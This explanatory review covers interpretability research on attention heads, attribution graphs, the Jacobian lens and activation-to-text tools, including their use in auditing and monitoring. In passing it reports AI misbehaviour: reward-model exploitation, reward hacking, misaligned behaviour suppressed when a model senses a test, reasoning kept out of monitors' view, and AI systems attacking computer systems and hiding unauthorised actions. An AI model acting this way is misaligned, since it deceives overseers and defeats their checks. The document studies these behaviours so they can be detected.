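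In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested whether findings about retrieval heads carry over between models of the same size. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports that US companies file with the regulator, and used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked the heads by how strongly each one retrieved text relevant to the question. They then removed the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

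Within a model, removing the heads for one task also hurt performance on the other tasks, which suggests a shared pool of retrieval heads rather than a separate set for each kind of fact. Copying the removed heads' normal outputs back in restored much or nearly all of the lost probability of the right answer, while copying in the outputs of other heads from the same layers did not.

Much less carried over between models. If removing the heads for a task did a lot of damage in one model, removing the heads for the same task often did not in another. The results for one model explained only 2–15% of the variation in another. The models were more alike in which tasks suffered when heads were removed, with 18–59% of the variation shared. Perhaps some tasks are harder and fail first whichever heads are removed.

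An auditor could therefore expect another model of this size to have retrieval heads, but would have to find them and measure what they do again. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for heads that help a model recognise which task it is doing. Researchers found these heads using film reviews, then tested the models without them on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to near zero on three of the six. In Yi-34B, accuracy fell on a different mix of datasets, and in two Qwen models the effects were weaker.

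### Multiple choice in Chinchilla 70B

The most detailed study of attention heads in a model of this size is still *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which examined Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't answer them. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely better than guessing among four, while the 70-billion-parameter version was right 68% of the time. The researchers suspect that the smaller model failed because such questions are rare in training text, not because the task is inherently hard.

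Standard methods worked at this size. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly switched to the first question's answer.

The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. They choose the letter using information that other heads have gathered from the text of the correct answer. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. The number is unsurprising, since four labels need at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, but the result does show that, on these questions, the heads needed little beyond which of the four labels was correct.

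The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation made no difference, but when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

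These heads exist and matter in a 70-billion-parameter model, but a short description of what they do didn't hold outside the original format. Lieberum and colleagues also didn't examine what the heads do on ordinary text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a head first identified on multiple-choice questions also responded to many other things.

### What newer designs change

Models have changed in architecture as well as size since GPT-2. Many recent models use grouped-query attention. Researchers can still remove one head's output in these models, but patching a key alters every head that shares it.

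*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped queries. In Pythia, high induction scores were scattered over many layers, and the number of high-scoring heads grew with model size. Qwen2.5-7B had notably fewer such heads than Pythia-6.9B, and they were concentrated in the middle of the network. The contributions to completing "John gave a drink to" were also scattered in Pythia. The comparison suggests that size doesn't explain every change, but it doesn't prove that grouped queries cause the concentration, because the two families also differ in their training data and much else.

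Another design, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one shared vector. In a model with 192 such heads, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found five induction heads, all in the same layer. The researchers suspect that the shared vector makes grouping them in one layer more efficient, but five heads in one model can't establish that.

Hybrid models change more. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about 5 billion comparisons per head for a text of 100,000 tokens. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. In its simplest form, it updates a matrix $S$ at each token and reads from it with the query:

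$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_tk_t^{\top}, \qquad S_tq_t = \sum_{j\le t}(k_j\cdot q_t)\,v_j.$$

The amount of computation now grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But if the keys have 128 dimensions, no more than 128 of them can be at right angles to each other, so in a long text the memories interfere with each other, much as features in superposition do. This makes exact retrieval less reliable, so hybrid models keep some ordinary attention.

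*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that retrieval in such hybrids depends entirely on the ordinary attention layers. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) finds a similar division in a hybrid that uses state-space layers, a related kind of running memory. Removing heads one at a time showed that 11 of its 20 attention heads were crucial for retrieval, compared with 5 of its 492 state-space heads. The researchers expected this because they had kept the original model's retrieval heads. In a hybrid trained from scratch, retrieval heads are not guaranteed to form in the attention layers, and *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) warns that if they all formed in the linear parts, the design would lose much of its advantage.

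Engineers have begun to use differences between heads to design models. Most developers who build hybrids of ordinary and linear attention choose between the two for each layer. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the choice for each head when they converted Qwen3-1.7B into a hybrid. They measured how much each head contributed to the right answer on a long-text retrieval task, kept ordinary attention for the heads that contributed most, and gave the rest linear attention. With one head in eight using ordinary attention, the model matched the long-text performance of a hybrid that used it in one layer in four. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses the same idea to save memory, by storing distant text only for retrieval heads.

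This is useful evidence for specialisation because the predictions had practical consequences. If retrieval had been spread evenly over the heads, choosing among them would have made little difference. But Tan and colleagues trained the model further after the conversion, so the heads that kept ordinary attention may have learned new functions. The experiment was also limited to a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

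Mixture-of-experts layers probably affect attention heads less than they affect neurons. They usually leave attention unchanged, so every head still runs on every token. The induction heads found in OLMoE and the retrieval heads found in Mixtral are consistent with this.

A more basic problem is that in looped models, which run the same layers several times, the same weights can do different work on each pass. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the ablations of induction and function-vector heads in models with up to 3 billion parameters. For the looped models, it therefore has to treat each use of a head as a separate unit.

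### Where the evidence runs out

| Model size | Does the kind of head exist? | Does the model depend on it? | Does it do only that job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 billion parameters | Yes, in several families | Yes, though how much varies with the task and the model | Often not |
| 7 to 14 billion | Yes, in several families | Yes for copying and retrieval; little for induction heads in few-shot learning | Few direct tests |
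| 27 to 70 billion | Yes, in a handful of models | Yes for a few tasks | One partly failed description, in Chinchilla |
| Above 70 billion | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

None of these studies covers a model with more than 70 billion parameters, whereas Cammarata reports looking at neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku is not in the table because Anthropic has not published its size. The work on its heads is the best evidence from a production model about whether a head has several jobs, but it covers only a few heads.

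The evidence at 27 to 70 billion parameters also comes from different tasks in different models, most of them older designs. It can't establish a trend, because any difference from a smaller model could come from the training data, the design or the test.

### An experiment on one family of models

A developer could separate these causes by training models with 1, 10, 100 and 500 billion parameters on the same text with the same attention design. At the smallest size, it could also train several copies from different random starts to see how much the heads vary by chance. Another copy at that size could use ordinary attention instead of grouped-query attention.

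Researchers would score every head in each model for induction, function vectors and retrieval. They would then remove the highest-scoring heads and, for comparison, control heads from the same layers whose removal does similar general damage. They would do this in steps, from 0.1% to 20% of all heads, and measure copying, few-shot accuracy and retrieval at each step, because removing five heads and removing 2% of heads can give opposite impressions of the same model. They would also have to separate heads that score high on more than one measure, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

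To find out whether the heads have other functions, the researchers would sample ordinary text where each head attends strongly and count how often its named function explains the attention. Another group should write the description of that function beforehand, using different text.

If the trend Yin and Steinhardt found continues in the 100- and 500-billion-parameter models, removing the purer induction heads should still disrupt copying but should harm few-shot accuracy no more than removing the control heads. If larger models spread each job across more heads, researchers would have to remove a larger share of heads to do the same damage. A company could run the ablations and the text sampling on its production models and publish the results without releasing any weights.

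## How much of a production model's behaviour can be explained?

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, researchers have to show how its neurons, features and heads worked together on that prompt, not just what each one does. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers attempted this in detail on a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing chains of features through it. They explained some answers well but got no satisfying insight from most of the prompts they tried. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved from explaining whole models towards more practical aims.

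### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. To build these graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are usually easier to read than neurons. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

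Next, they run the original model on a prompt and record where every attention head attends. They hold these attention patterns fixed, along with the numbers the model uses to rescale the residual stream. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add an error term equal to the difference. The error terms guarantee that the resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

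With these parts frozen, the direct effect of feature $s$ on the input of a later feature $t$ is linear:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every direct route between the two features, through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The contributions from all sources add up to the later feature's input. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a feature that makes a model say "Austin".

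| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| "Say a capital" | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 30% |
| "Dallas" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| Error terms | | | 0.5 | 12.5% |

A feature can also act through other features. If 80% of the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas", then "Dallas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin" through "Texas" and 7.5% directly, or 47.5% in total. When a matrix $P$ holds all such shares, ignoring their signs, the sum over paths of every length is

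$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I-P)^{-1} - I.$$

Ameisen and colleagues use these totals to prune the graph, which can have millions of links even for a short prompt. They typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. The finished graph describes the replacement model, so researchers still have to test it by intervening on the original model.

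### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found signs of both in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital. The Texas and naming-a-capital features then promoted "Austin". The graph also showed direct links from Dallas to Austin.

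To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features in Haiku to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

They then replaced the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still said "Dallas", which is strong evidence for the two-step route. Replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the circuit.

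The intervention method forces the effects before a chosen layer to match the graph, so some agreement between the graph and the experiment is guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

The same method revealed planning in poems. Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". In a related test, steering towards a different word changed the ending only when applied at the line break. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model doesn't plan the other poems or the transcoder lacks the features for them.

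In a case closer to a safety audit, Anthropic had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One bias favoured adding a second poem about the first whenever a user asked for a poem. Features for these biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant. Suppressing the features cut the probability of starting the second poem from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate for soup, most of the influence came from routes that didn't involve these features, so they explained only part of that behaviour.

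### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure isn't an estimate of how much of Haiku's behaviour they could explain, because they chose the prompts, judged for themselves what counted as insight, and say that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the model still produced the same next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text.

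Small gaps also add up along a path. In one graph from that model, features rather than error terms accounted for 80% of the inputs to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. For a graph with ordinary transcoders, the figures were 78% and 37%. In another graph, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. If each step lost about a fifth of the influence, about 60% and 40% would remain after paths of these lengths, which is close to the measured figures.

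Sometimes error terms leave almost all of the model's computation unexplained. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could see refusal features at the end of the prompt but couldn't trace what had activated them. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to handle unusual prompts like this one worst, and an auditor would particularly want to understand them.

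Graphs that freeze attention also can't explain why heads attend where they do. When Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the letter "B" back to features on the correct option. It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that depended on where the heads attended. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

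The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model makes up an answer about a name it only half recognises, this may be because the "can't answer" features were inactive, which the graph wouldn't show.

Even a complete graph of one prompt might not apply to others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders reduce the error, but their features were more specific, which can make it harder to see that two prompts use the same mechanism.

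### What later work added

Kamath and colleagues developed QK attributions, which explain some previously unexplained attention behaviour. For example, the attributions helped to explain how a head in Haiku finds the right answer to a multiple-choice question. But if 200 features are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 feature pairs to consider for every head.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons, but they selected the neurons by zeroing all those below a fixed threshold. Arora and colleagues later traced neuron circuits, which avoid the transcoder's reconstruction errors but do not explain the attention patterns.

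### The case for a full account

A partial explanation of a model can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an audit would find it half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. It would fall to about 0.1% if the audit could find the behaviour 99% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method could provide only very modest reassurance if it found nothing. A full account could also, in principle, cover problems that nobody has thought to look for.

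There is some evidence that explanations can extend beyond single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues studied every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Haiku, using only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For 36 + 59, some features estimated the rough size of the answer, while others combined the 6 and the 9 to get a final digit of 5. But addition is unusually orderly. Across the whole model, interference weights obscure the real connections. They can be filtered out by checking which features are active together, but this can also remove real connections through which one feature suppresses another.

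Some researchers defend the pursuit of a full account as basic science. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. A commenter on the post objected that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, noting that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps, which could greatly reduce the risks from AI.

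*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that practical projects compare interpretability with simpler methods that don't require the same extra work. Researchers will therefore, it argues, keep whatever performs well on the chosen tasks, which may not be what helps them understand the model.

The recent findings about neurons make the ambitious goal look somewhat easier to reach. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, researchers already have parts they can interpret and can concentrate on how those parts interact. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers are still working on the problem.

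### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. They point to self-repair, superposition across layers, and persistent errors in learned dictionaries. Models built to be readable remain too expensive to compete with the best ordinary ones.

The behaviour that matters most has also become harder to trace, because models now work as agents that write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many turns. An attribution graph explains a model's output of a single token, so a complete account of an agent that writes 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 graphs, plus an explanation of how they fit together.

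When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had also become better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

This was useful without a full explanation of how the model recognised tests. But a steering vector can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify that behaviour changed because the model was less aware of the test. A better understanding of the mechanism could help with that.

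The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It tries simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. In exploratory projects, researchers spend about two weeks exploring before they look for a task that can test what they have found. The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody expected. It also wants some ambitious work to continue, but thinks such work should also be judged by its results on tasks.

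### Why Anthropic followed a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities largely because of current problems. Lindsey (2026), who was also first author of the Haiku study, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

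Lindsey gives two urgent uses for such tools. One is monitoring, because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan something harmful without writing the plan down, a monitor has to inspect its activations.

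The other use is investigating incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. An investigator wants to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and the model's output may not show this.

The team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise, and it continued to study features during 2026. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) covered how to predict which features will steer a model, and the June edition covered sparse autoencoders that average over a whole turn of conversation. So the team has mainly changed what it expects its explanations to achieve, and how soon.

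### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is one of the coarser tools that became popular in 2026. It translates an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it that July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

An older tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the final layer's output into word scores. This works only if a direction means the same thing in the middle layer as in the final one. The J-lens converts the activation into the final layer's coordinates before applying the matrix.

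To find the conversion, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final layer at that position and every later one. For small changes this relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. They average these matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \underset{t'\,\ge\,t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)},$$

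where $h_L$ is the residual stream at the final layer.

They then apply the result to an activation and convert it into word scores with the model's own output matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the output matrix reads "print" from the first coordinate and "bug" from the second, and the activation is $(3, 1)$. Without the rescaling step, the logit lens gives "print" a score of 3 and "bug" a score of 1. If the later layers on average swap the two coordinates and double the one that becomes the second, then

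$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The J-lens therefore ranks "bug" first, with a score of 6.

The average matters because a model uses the same concept differently in different prompts. A representation of Spain might lead to "Madrid" in a question about capitals and to "Spanish" in one about languages. Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of these specific uses and shows which outputs the representation generally makes more likely.

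In Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and malicious instructions hidden in search results. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout even when the model's output didn't mention a possible test. Removing these representations sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readout included "secretly" and "trick".

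The directions that the lens identifies contribute to the model's computation. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a similar intervention that disrupted a model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish and reason with that fact, but not its automatic processing of the language.

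The J-lens needs only one matrix per layer rather than a dictionary. But it normally finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues believe it captures the underlying structure only approximately. It also doesn't show how the model arrived at a concept. An auditor who sees "fake" in a readout knows that the model may suspect a test, but not which part of the prompt caused the suspicion or which heads and neurons were involved.

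Part of the noise comes from averaging, because derivatives at some positions are very unreliable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into clusters, calculate a separate Jacobian for each, and learn how to weight them. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. Their J++ lens is still a single matrix per layer, and it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better in all their evaluations.

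### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words can be ambiguous. "Test" and "user" might mean that the model suspects a test or that it is helping the user to write one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce full descriptions instead. They make two copies of the language model. One learns to turn an activation $h$ into text, and the other learns to turn that text back into an activation:

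$$h \;\to\; \text{text} \;\to\; \hat h.$$

Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when $\hat h$ is close to $h$, so the method needs no examples of correct descriptions. If the text describes only a user asking about medicine, the second copy has little information from which to reconstruct $h$. Adding that the user seems to be a nurse should bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, if the activation contains that information.

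The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the auditors checked these cases with other methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

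However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The copy that writes the text is a language model, so it can add a plausible detail that isn't in the activation. If that detail doesn't worsen the other copy's reconstruction, training does little to remove it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such a tool can invent the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor, and that nobody can trace a statement to a particular part of the activation. A sparse autoencoder's labels can also be wrong, but researchers can test a label by removing the feature and seeing what changes.

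A probe may be enough to detect a known problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers trained probes to detect this signal as the model runs.

Anthropic now bases some monitors of its production models on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them as a secondary defence is reasonable for now, because they can provide useful warnings even if an auditor can't treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

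### A fair test of decomposition

Full decomposition would be worthwhile if it helped people find problems that cheaper tools miss. A developer could test this by making 40 versions of a production model and training a different hidden behaviour into each of 20 of them. One team of auditors would use only the models' outputs and written reasoning. A second would also have probes, the J-lens and text descriptions of activations, and a third would have all of these plus attribution graphs. Each team would have the same total budget, which would have to cover training any transcoders. If the third team found 18 of the hidden behaviours and the second found 12, with equally few false alarms, the case for decomposition would be much stronger.

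The test would need a control for explanations that only sound right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, and even causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. Some auditors could therefore receive graphs with shuffled feature labels, without knowing it. If they did just as well, the real graphs would not explain the third team's success.

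Hidden behaviours that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so the developer should also test explanations of ordinary behaviour. Researchers would take 1,000 random moments from real use, including long tasks by agents, and explain the model's choice at each one. They would then use these explanations to predict how specific changes to the prompt or the activations would alter that choice. Another group would run the experiments and check whether these predictions were more accurate than those of people who had seen only the text. The share of moments where the explanations led to better predictions would be a more meaningful figure than the quarter of hand-picked prompts in the Haiku study.
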